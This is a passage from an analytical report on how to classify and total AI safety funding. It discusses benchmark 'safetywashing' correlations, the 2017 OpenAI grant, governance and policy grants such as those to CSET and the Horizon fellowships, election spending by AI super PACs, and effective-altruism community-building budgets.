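One donor's share doesn't show how the other donors divide the rest. The Herfindahl index, *H*, takes every donor into account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* defines it as the sum of the squared shares, and Smith and Ocampo (2022), in *The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration*, show that it equals the chance that two dollars picked at random went to the same firm, or in this case came from the same donor. When a coder adds a category, both dollars can come from the old count, both from the new category, or one from each, so

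new *H* = (1 − *w*)²*H* + *w*²*K* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*X*,

where *K* is the index within the new category. The last part is the cross term. To find *X*, multiply each donor's share of the old count by the same donor's share of the new category, and add up the results. If four other donors gave $10 million each in the original example, *H* is 0.40. Adding $50 million of ethics grants from five new, equal donors makes *X* zero and lowers *H* to 0.20. Adding community building, with the remaining $5 million from one of the four smaller donors, raises *H* to 0.51, and the cross term supplies nearly half of that. The index also depends on who counts as one donor: treating two donors with shares *a* and *b* as one raises it by 2*ab*. For two of the four smaller donors in the original count, that would be 0.02.

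## Research labelled as safety that may advance AI capabilities

Some research makes an AI model both safer and more useful. For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably causes fewer accidents and is also a better product. The stated-purpose rule counts such research as safety work whenever the grant description names a severe harm that the work should reduce. Critics would judge the research by its effects and exclude work that mainly advances capabilities, meaning what a model is able to do, because faster progress gives society less time to prepare for the risks. People who agree about what a project will produce may therefore still disagree about whether it counts.

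### How closely safety scores follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far common safety benchmarks simply track general ability. They use the title word for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests, such as maths problems and medical exam questions. Put them in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale each column to mean 0 and variance 1.
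2. Find the first principal component, *PC*₁, which is the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation between chat models.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

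A correlation of 100% means the more capable model always ranks as safer, and −100% means it always ranks as less safe. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
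| Graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Language questions chosen to fool older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting automated jailbreaks | TAP | −42.8% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, and it was hard to guess in advance which ones would. For example, two standard measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, gave very different results. The Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the other measure had a correlation of 20.1%.

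### Five kinds of disputed research

Training from human feedback pushes a model towards the answers that people prefer in comparisons. Supporters argue that a capable model can still pursue the wrong goal, so directing it is a separate problem from making it capable. Opponents reply that people prefer competent answers, so this training mostly rewards competence. The MT-Bench result supports the opponents as far as existing tests go, but these tests would not detect rare, dangerous failures, which might persist in more capable models.

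"Robustness" covers at least two problems: coping with unusual inputs, such as misspelled text or odd photographs, and resisting deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards. More capable models cope better with unusual inputs, and the correlation between capability and performance on one set of difficult images was 97.9%. More capable chat models were somewhat worse at resisting attacks, with correlations between −28% and −43% on three sets of jailbreaks. A coder who sees "robustness" in a grant description should therefore check whether the work concerns deliberate attacks.

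Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Ren and colleagues left it out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks, so the case that it may advance capabilities rests on argument rather than measurement. An engineer who understands why a model fails can use that knowledge to remove a dangerous behaviour or fix an ordinary weakness. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has both public benefit and for-profit value. Grant-funded research at a nonprofit could also have both.

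Benchmarks show the public what AI can do, including what may be dangerous, but they also give developers a target. Open Philanthropy labelled several benchmark grants as AI risk funding, including $680,000 to Daniel Kang for research on AI benchmarks and $70,000 to Epoch AI for improvements to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. A coder classifying such grants may not learn how a benchmark is used by asking the people who built it. In the interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), developers of safety benchmarks often did not know how, or whether, others were using their work.

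AI tools that speed up safety research are probably the hardest to separate from capabilities. An assistant that can design and run alignment experiments can also design and run experiments on making models stronger. A related field, scalable oversight, studies ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Its supporters see no other way to control systems that surpass human experts. Ren and colleagues think that many of its methods are repackaged capability research, partly because researchers test them on question-answering benchmarks such as GPQA. Funders also combine safety and capabilities aims. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Foresight's 2026 call for "AI for Science & Safety" projects covered AI-first science as well as coordination and accountability, and required grantees to make all their work open-source. Open-sourcing the work also lets developers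 of more capable models use it.

### Whether a correlation could decide which grants count

A numerical test would save coders a lot of argument, but this one applies to benchmarks, and few grants specify one. A high correlation also shows only that more capable models score better, not that research aimed at the benchmark makes models more capable.

The 40% threshold is imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about zero to about 70%. That range assumes the models are independent, but several come from the same families. Most of the bias research that Ren and colleagues examined would also qualify under the threshold, while McAleese and Weiss-Blatt both exclude work on fairness.

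Later studies mostly concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools, and they give a mixed picture:

- *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that capability and safety gains are only partly correlated. Training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general scaling would predict.
- *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds early evidence, from several benchmarks, that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.
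- *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared how rarely models completed harmful tasks with how well they recognised harmless behaviour. The correlation was near zero across all the models but unstable in small groups of them.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also argues that GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than GPT-2 because it can help to design weapons and GPT-2 can't. These points don't overturn the 2024 result, which applies to particular benchmarks and to models that are now old, but they suggest that a grant could pass or fail depending on which models and tests the coder chose.

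If a grant promises to raise scores on a named benchmark, and those scores correlate closely with capability, the coder has a good reason to mark the grant as disputed.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) acknowledges that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support and a partnership.

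The grant's main purpose was to gain influence over OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member. Open Philanthropy expected this role to do more good than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups working only to reduce risks. It also disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

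Both Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures placed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. A coder who classifies grants by their stated purpose or the funder's label therefore counts all of it as safety funding, while one who classifies by the work funded leaves most of it out.

Critics say that the $30 million grant to OpenAI helped to start a dangerous race, both by paying for research and by encouraging people worried about AI risk to work there. Defenders reply that a board seat at such an important company was well worth the money, and that the grant made little difference to the speed of AI progress. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster progress was a bad thing, all else being equal, but that OpenAI had also set some important precedents. He added that the grant was largely a way to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. Whether the grant was good for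 safety depends mainly on how much safer the board seat made OpenAI compared with how much the grant sped it up, and nobody has measured either.

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* forecast spending of $10.5 million for 2017. That figure can't include OpenAI's full $10 million instalment unless everyone else spent only $500,000. Adding the instalment brings the 2017 total to about $20.5 million, and Open Philanthropy's share to at least 49%, even if it funded none of the other spending. The increase would be slightly smaller if the forecast already includes some of OpenAI's safety spending.

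Counting commitments makes the effect larger. Among Open Philanthropy's grants, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* lists $3.75 million over three years, *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) lists $2.0 million, and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* lists $0.4 million. These three grants total $6.1 million. Adding the OpenAI grant brings the sum to $36.1 million, of which OpenAI accounts for 83%. Including Open Philanthropy's other 2017 AI grants would lower that percentage, but they would have to total nearly $24 million to bring it down to half.

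### Equity stakes

The OpenAI grant gave Open Philanthropy no equity, but FTX bought a stake in Anthropic for about $500 million in 2022. That purchase doesn't clearly appear in any of the published counts. Weiss-Blatt's total is half a billion dollars, most of it from Open Philanthropy, so it can't include the FTX purchase. McAleese's yearly series relies on grant databases that don't cover a cryptocurrency exchange's share purchases. The unexplained $883 million total is large enough to include the stake.

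It makes sense not to count FTX's purchase of Anthropic shares as a donation, because an investor, unlike a donor, receives something that may be worth more later. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the shares for more than FTX had paid and used the proceeds to repay creditors.

*A grant isn't always the right tool* (Anderson and Brown, 2026) describes how foundations can also make charitable investments through loans, equity and other repayable capital, although few do. If a foundation lends $1 million, gets it back and lends it again, a coder who adds up the loans will count $2 million. Such investments can appear in grant lists. Longterm Wiki's *Kainomyx — Antimalarial Drug (2025)*, copied from Coefficient Giving's records, shows an $899,999 investment in a drug company among the funder's grants.

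In October 2026, Coefficient Giving committed to donating, by default, any equity it receives from investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The aim is to keep its AI policy work independent of any financial interest in the companies it funds, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports, but grants will remain its main method.

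Since Coefficient Giving keeps no stake, such an investment costs it about as much as a grant of the same size. A coder could reasonably include the price paid for shares in an AI safety company, on a separate line. The donated shares belong under global health, and later changes in their value shouldn't affect the AI figure. Counting both the purchase and the donation in a total that covers both causes would record the same spending twice.

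### Measurement, mixed portfolios and gifts of compute

In 2026, Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. That is more than double what it gave in the previous four years. The money will expand Epoch AI's benchmarking and data work and add programmes on the economics of AI. Coefficient Giving doesn't name a particular harm in its description of the renewal, so readers have to infer the purpose from its wider strategy, in which it treats making AI progress visible as a way to reduce severe risks. The economics programmes fit that aim less well, and Coefficient Giving hasn't published a breakdown of the grant.

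This one renewal is larger than the $63.6 million that McAleese counted from the funder for all of 2024. But Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026, so a coder's decision to include or exclude the renewal would change that total by less than 7%.

Schmidt Sciences' AI portfolio is mostly about beneficial AI in a broad sense and accelerating capabilities, but it also includes a safety programme, now called Science of Trustworthy AI, which gave more than $10 million to 27 projects in 2025. Counting the whole portfolio as safety funding would include research meant to accelerate capabilities, and leaving out the funder would miss the safety programme. The programme's own grants also need checking, because it has since funded 21 projects on inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while working out an answer. More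 of this computation often produces better answers, so the projects could serve either safety or capabilities. Schmidt Sciences hasn't published their total cost.

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged compute "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the pledge under "Not included". A company that gives away its own computing time can value it at the market price, which may be far above what it costs to supply. The amount of a cash grant for compute is what the funder paid, as when Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $2.6 million over three years so that Jacob Steinhardt's lab could buy compute for AI safety research.

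The share of funding that comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, depends on how Nvidia's pledge is counted. The *Bulletin*'s estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, with some overlap between funders, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is 54% of that. Adding Nvidia's whole pledge lowers the share to 48%, while adding only one year's $50 million lowers it to 53%. Gifts of compute should be listed separately, with their value labelled as the donor's own valuation.

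### A test for grant descriptions

A coder can apply the model rule to these cases with four questions:

1. Does the description, or the funder's published strategy for this kind of work, name a severe harm from advanced AI that the work should reduce? If not, leave the grant out. If there is too little information to tell, mark it as unclear.
2. Cross out every mention of safety. Would an AI company pay for the remaining work just to improve its products? If so, count the grant but flag it as overlapping with capabilities.
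3. Does the recipient mainly build more capable AI, and is it free to spend the money on anything? If so, flag the grant as well.
4. Did the donor give cash and get nothing back that it could sell or collect? If not, use a separate line.

The coder then reports the total with and without the flagged grants.

| Funding | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, $30 million | Count and flag |
| Epoch AI renewal, $68 million | Count and flag |
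| Compute for Steinhardt's lab, $2.6 million | Count |
| Schmidt Sciences' 27 safety projects, over $10 million | Count, then check each project for overlap |
| Nvidia's compute, $250 million | Separate line |
| Coefficient Giving's investments in AI safety companies | Separate line, at the price paid |
| FTX's stake in Anthropic, about $500 million | Leave out unless a safety purpose is documented |

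The test will probably overcount safety funding, because applicants know what funders want to read. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, along with public relations and the habit of treating anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety work. A coder who has only the grant description can't detect ordinary capability research described in safety terms. Reading a sample of the resulting papers would catch some of these projects, though only years later.

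Very short descriptions cause the opposite error. "FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements" doesn't mention a harm, so a strict coder who doesn't look up the funder's strategy will exclude it. The second question also flags too many grants, because companies want almost any safety method that works. The flagged subtotal is therefore the amount of money open to dispute, and the amount that advances capabilities is probably smaller.

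Hindsight can also cause errors. A coder who knows that OpenAI became one of the world's leading AI companies may be tempted to remove the 2017 grant, or to keep it because the board seat seems valuable in retrospect. The grant's classification should depend on what the funder wrote at the time. Otherwise, the total for 2017 will change whenever opinions of OpenAI change.

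## AI governance, policy and advocacy

AI governance is work on the laws, standards and company policies that control how people build and use AI. Much of it aims to prevent a catastrophe, as alignment research does, so grants for it usually count as AI safety funding under a stated-purpose rule. People disagree about whether advice to officials belongs in the same total as technical research, and about how to treat policy groups that also work on other subjects. These decisions affect how a lot of money is classified. For example, one policy centre at Georgetown University has received more than three times as much from Open Philanthropy as OpenAI did.

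### What the category holds

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a deadline in January 2026, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. According to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, the call covered technical governance, government policy, the safety policies of leading AI companies, international cooperation, law and liability, and strategic analysis.

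Technical governance is the hardest of these to classify. It includes evaluations, standards and compute governance, which uses control over advanced chips to influence who can train powerful models. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign $615,000 to work on zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits. Such proofs could let a company show that its model meets a requirement without revealing the model. The research is technical, but its likely users are auditors and regulators.

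A coder who follows Coefficient Giving in classifying evaluations as governance would cut the $28 million technical total in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* to about $9 million.

Other grants fund placement programmes, which pay the salaries of experts who work in government, and journalism fellowships, which do the same for reporters who cover AI. Campaign groups try to change laws or public opinion. Benjamin Todd reports in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $1.6 million to the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and $1.1 million to the center itself. Political committees spend money for or against candidates.

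| Count | Treatment of governance |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2019 ($40 million) | Included, under the funder's AI label |
| McAleese, 2024 ($63.6 million from Open Philanthropy) | Included |
| *Brief analysis*, 2024 ($28 million) | Policy left out, evaluations included |
| Coefficient Giving's technical total, 2024 ($46 million) | Left out |
| Coefficient Giving's wider total, 2024 ($168 million) | Not stated |
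| *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, 2025 ($400 million from Coefficient Giving) | Included |

The *Bulletin*'s figure includes governance because it covers Coefficient Giving's whole AI fund. That fund supports technical safety, policy and capacity building, according to My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. None of these counts includes election spending.

### The Georgetown centre

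In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown, and explained the decision in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It added $8 million in January 2021, and in August 2021 it recommended another $38.9 million over three years. It placed all three grants, which total $101.9 million, under "potential risks from advanced AI".

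Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, reported the last grant as $42 million in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*. That is $3 million more than the funder's figure, and the article doesn't explain the difference. A coder should use the funder's figure, because the other grants in the count also come from the funder's records.

CSET studies how new technologies affect national and international security, a wider subject than AI safety, and it began with AI. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown* presented it as mainly an AI centre. The Hoya reported that by the time of the $38.9 million grant, CSET had produced more than 120 reports, on topics including military AI and robotics patents, and was planning work on biotechnology. Open Philanthropy didn't divide any of the three grants by subject.

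Open Philanthropy's reasons for the first grant were clearly about safety, though. It thought that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, which doesn't prevent accidents or arms races and could make both more likely. It argued that better advice could reduce those risks. It also worried that CSET might do harm by attracting premature regulation. Under the model rule, a coder should count all three grants and flag them as multi-aim.

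Much of the field's recorded funding then depends on CSET:

- **2019:** The $55 million grant is larger than 80,000 Hours' whole estimate of $40 million for the year. That is possible because 80,000 Hours averaged three years of Open Philanthropy's grants. If those years were 2017 to 2019, CSET supplied about $18 million of the $40 million and the OpenAI grant another $10 million, so two disputed grants made up around 70% of the estimate.
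- **2020:** CSET received no new grant, but an equal instalment of the first would be $11 million. McAleese quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that spending on AI risk that year was between $10 million and $50 million. The bottom of that range can't include CSET.
- **2021:** The year's two grants come to $46.9 million, slightly more than McAleese counts from Open Philanthropy for the whole of 2023.

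Counting CSET as AI safety funding also raises the share from the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, which provided nearly all of CSET's money. McAleese gives running totals for AI safety of $336 million from Open Philanthropy, $53 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $32 million from the FTX Future Fund and about $10 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's share of the four is 78%. If its total includes all three CSET grants, as their label suggests, dropping them lowers the share to 71%. Those three grants, out of about 200 from Open Philanthropy, would make up 30% of its total.

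### Where security policy stops being safety

Smaller grants affect the total less, but they are more useful for testing where the boundary lies. For example, Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants include $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, for an "AI Chip Export Control Initiative." Governments may restrict chip exports to keep a military or commercial lead over a rival, or to stop dangerous models from spreading beyond the reach of regulators. Only the second reason counts as safety under the model rule, but the grant's title fits both.

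A coder can ask whether the project would still be worth funding if advanced AI carried no risk of accidents, loss of control or catastrophic misuse. A project to protect one country's chip industry would be, but one that tracks chips so that inspectors can verify a limit on training would not. Open Philanthropy treated the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority as a source of danger when it argued for funding CSET, which supports this distinction.

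The export-control grant should probably count, because Coefficient Giving's governance call lists compute governance as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. But the coder should flag its overlap with security policy, and remove the grant if they later find a project description that mentions only competition with China.

Some related grants are harder to code from a database entry. Open Philanthropy gave $1.6 million in general support to SeedAI, an AI policy nonprofit, and $500,000 for leadership training to Speculative Technologies, which helps people set up ambitious research programmes. Neither entry mentions a harm, so without a fuller description, a coder should mark both grants as unclear.

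Funders' labels also aren't enough to determine which grants count as AI safety funding. Open Philanthropy categorized $2.3 million for Global Shield's advocacy on global catastrophic risks as AI funding, although such risks also include pandemics and nuclear war. It categorized an $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin for "AI Safety Research" under global catastrophic risks. Anyone filtering by the AI label would include the broad campaign and miss the safety research.

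### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology experts in the US government and in think tanks. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows.

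Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest because the funder had financial ties to AI companies and policy interests in the issues its fellows were working on. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the funder's network would draw lawmakers' attention away from present-day harms such as bias and misinformation.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, and rejected the suggestion of a financial motive. Both pointed out that other organisations also fund technology fellows in Congress, which federal law permits.

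Politico also found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. This weakens the claim that fellows' views played no part in selection, but it doesn't show that Horizon chose fellows for those views. The same document said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

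The grants clearly belong in an AI safety count if the critics are right that the fellowships promote concern about catastrophic AI risk, but they look more like support for good government if Horizon is right that it only supplies expertise. The solution is to code the grants by the funder's purpose, whatever the fellows go on to do, and to flag them because some fellows work on biosecurity.

The size of later grants is also hard to establish. Levine wouldn't give Politico a figure for spending after the first $3 million, and Zwetsloot didn't answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon also pays fellows at CSET, so CSET benefits more from Open Philanthropy than its own grants show.

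### Journalism

Grants for journalism raise a similar difficulty. Tarbell, which pays and trains reporters to cover AI, grew out of a fellowship at the nonprofit Training for Good. Open Philanthropy labeled its $999,000 grant for journalists there as community growth, but labeled $461,069 for the nonprofit's running costs and EU technology policy fellowship as AI risk. Counting grants by label therefore includes the policy fellowship but excludes the journalism fellowship.

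Todd listed Tarbell among places where AI safety donors might give, so at least some donors see it as safety work. A grant that required reporters to write about catastrophe would easily pass a stated-purpose rule, but it would pay for worse journalism. A coder should count a journalism grant if the funder gives AI risk as its reason, record it as public communication, and exclude general support for technology reporting.

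### Political money

Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, as Todd notes, so their grant databases contain no gifts to candidates or to super PACs, the American committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission, but some have affiliated nonprofits that don't have to name their donors.

Two networks dominated AI spending in the 2026 US midterm elections. Leading the Future, with money from the president of OpenAI and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation. Public First, with money from Anthropic and its chief executive, wants stronger safeguards. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one New York candidate, Alex Bores, who lost.

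AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million over the whole election cycle, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). By mid-October, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*), and Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Together, the last two figures come to $76.4 million, reasonably close to the tracker's total, although Curi's figure also covers individual donors.

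Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports a much larger figure, over $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The other totals measure spending rather than contributions. The report also counts Anthropic as part of the industry, so some dollars probably appear in both the $180 million industry total and the $48 million safety total.

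Even a single network's funding can be hard to establish. Stan reports that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished the elections with just over $20 million. Its reported spending explains all but roughly $50 million of the difference. Some of the original sum may have been promises, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. A coder should enter only money that a committee has received or spent, and should not add receipts and spending together.

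Only the $48 million could plausibly count as AI safety funding, since much of the full $180 million paid for opposition to the rules that safety groups wanted. Adding the $48 million to McAleese's total for 2024 would have cut Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 40%. Grants have grown so much since then that adding it to the *Bulletin*'s estimates for 2026 would lower Coefficient Giving's share by less than two percentage points.

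Election spending belongs on a separate line that covers the whole two-year cycle. Gifts for policy work outside elections need their own entry. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. Because this is company money for non-election advocacy, neither a foundation's database nor a tally of campaign spending would include it.

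### Together, apart or out

One argument for a single total covering research and governance is that funders group them together. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* names both as the new fund's main focus. The two also depend on each other, because a test for dangerous capabilities achieves little if nobody has to act on the result, and a law that requires safe models needs tests. The coding rule is to judge a governance grant by its written purpose, as with a research grant.

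But a single total can't show which kind of work is short of money. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) tracks governance and interpretability separately and found that governance funding outpaced governance publications, while interpretability attracted far more scientific attention than its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. The $1 million looks much too low, since Open Philanthropy gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability in one 2023 grant.

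To count governance separately, a coder can ask who will use a grant's main product. The grant is technical if the product is mainly for researchers and engineers, and governance if it is for officials, company policy staff or the public. Evaluations should have their own subtotal, because both groups use them and they are large enough to reverse a trend. A general-purpose count works best if its total includes governance and these subtotals are listed, so that readers can subtract governance if they want to.

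Excluding every grant with disputed effects would leave few to count, because it would remove research that may advance capabilities as well as the governance work that some people want to leave out. In governance, for example, Raji argued that licensing advanced AI would protect a few leading companies, while Levine replied that such rules would burden those companies most. Whether a policy grant improved safety can depend on who is right.

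A better reason to leave governance out is that the reader only wants to know how much research is going on. The coder would then count a grant only if its main product is new knowledge about AI systems or a method for making them safer. This rule excludes CSET, Horizon, Tarbell and the export-control project, so the coder should call the result "technical safety research" instead of "AI safety funding".

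## Effective-altruism community building and training programmes

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then do it. They have mostly focused on global health, animal welfare and risks to humanity's long-term future, including AI.

The movement supplied many of the people who now work on AI safety, so a count that ignores its community spending misses part of what built the field. But the same conferences and careers advice also sent people into global health and animal welfare. How much of the spending belongs to AI safety depends on the kind of organisation:

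- MATS, BlueDot Impact and Kairos train people for AI safety. MATS places research fellows with mentors, BlueDot runs courses, and Kairos supports university groups and runs SPAR, a large research training programme.
- 80,000 Hours gives careers advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement's groups and conferences. Both have served several causes.
- Lightcone Infrastructure runs the web forum LessWrong and an event venue, Lighthaven, in Berkeley, California. People use both for many subjects besides AI.

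### How much money there is, and who gives it

The best figures come from the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which studied effective altruism's "meta" funding from 2021 to 2023 for a group of donors. Meta projects do good indirectly, by comparing causes, raising money, training people or building the movement. CEARCH's totals come from a spreadsheet of grants, partly redacted in the public version. It also interviewed funders and sent a questionnaire, the *EA Meta Funding Survey*, to people who had sought such funding. CEARCH left out FTX's grants because the bankruptcy was forcing grantees to return money, which made the grants more like loans. An EA Funds employee disputed much of what CEARCH wrote about EA Funds, but not the totals.

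Meta funding was $109 million in 2021, $193 million in 2022 and $117 million in 2023. Most of it went to longtermist work, meaning work on risks to the long-term future:

| Cause | 2021–2023 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist (AI, biosecurity, nuclear war and similar risks) | 274 | 65% |
| Global health and development | 67 | 16% |
| Several causes at once | 53 | 13% |
| Animal welfare | 25 | 6% |
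| Total | 419 | 100% |

CEARCH also divided the money by activity. Talent development received $121 million, of which $106 million was longtermist. Research on priorities received $92 million, a figure CEARCH considers too high relative to the others, and fundraising received $13 million. The remaining $193 million paid for events, student groups, shared offices, books and other community building. The $106 million for longtermist talent development is the closest published figure to spending on AI safety training in those years, but it includes training for biosecurity and nuclear policy and excludes spending on the student groups through which many people first heard of AI risk.

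Open Philanthropy gave $299 million of the $419 million, or 71%. The next largest funder was GiveWell, which recommends global health charities and gave $41 million. CEARCH doesn't give Open Philanthropy's share of the longtermist money, but its other figures imply a minimum. Longtermist work received $274 million and everything else received $145 million, which presumably included GiveWell's $41 million. If so, Open Philanthropy gave at most $104 million outside longtermism and at least $195 million within it, again about 71% of the funding. Its true share is probably higher, because some of the $145 million also came from EA Funds and several smaller funders, which gave mainly to work that spans causes.

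In McAleese's count for 2024, Open Philanthropy provided 57% of AI safety funding. Adding an average year of longtermist talent funding, about $35 million, raises that share to 60.6% if Open Philanthropy gave 71% of the added money. Adding an average year of all longtermist meta funding raises it to 63.5%. These figures are rough because they combine different years and McAleese's total already includes some training grants.

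The effect is much smaller when the comparison is restricted to the same funders, with community building raising the largest donor's share by less than three percentage points. In McAleese's running totals, Open Philanthropy gave 84% of the combined grants from three funders: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. In CEARCH's figures, which replace the Long-Term Future Fund with its parent, EA Funds, Open Philanthropy gave about 87%.

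### One programme under two labels

In 2023 Open Philanthropy funded MATS's fourth cohort through two organisations. It gave $1,240,840 through AI Safety Support and filed that grant under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. It gave another $428,942 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and filed that grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Both grants supported the same fellows and training, but anyone searching by the AI label would find only 26% of the money.

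Open Philanthropy continued to split MATS's funding between the two labels. Its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $3,382,029 in June 2024 under catastrophic-risk capacity building. A later grant of $2.3 million for "AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)" has the same label, while a grant of $660,000 for "AI Safety Research Expenses" appears in Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants.

Labels for careers advice depend on whom the recipient advises. Open Philanthropy placed every grant to 80,000 Hours under catastrophic-risk capacity building, but put $2 million for Probably Good, a careers adviser that covers many causes, under "Effective Giving & Careers". Longterm Wiki's *Animal Advocacy Careers — General Support (2025)* lists $1.5 million for a third adviser under farm animal welfare. These labels are sensible, and a coder can use them to rule out the last two grants quickly.

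Labels also change after the funder makes a grant. When Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $1,125,000 for 80,000 Hours, it described the grant as one of several to organisations that expand and support the effective altruism community. Its list of grants to 80,000 Hours now puts this one under catastrophic-risk capacity building. *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* uses an earlier name for the team responsible for such grants, which described both its method and its motive.

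Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes the fund that now supports cross-cutting work of this kind, including projects that strengthen effective altruism. According to the page, the fund's grants fall outside Coefficient Giving's dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, but the classification of grants can change. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that the fund's recorded total for 2025 fell by about $12 million in autumn 2026, apparently because Coefficient Giving had re-dated or reclassified grants.

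Newer records may be easier to code. Coefficient Giving has replaced its 2021 call for outreach projects with two calls, according to a notice the Depression Center reposted as *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk*. One is for building capacity to address risks from transformative AI, and the other covers effective altruism, catastrophic risks and other topics.

### 80,000 Hours and Kairos

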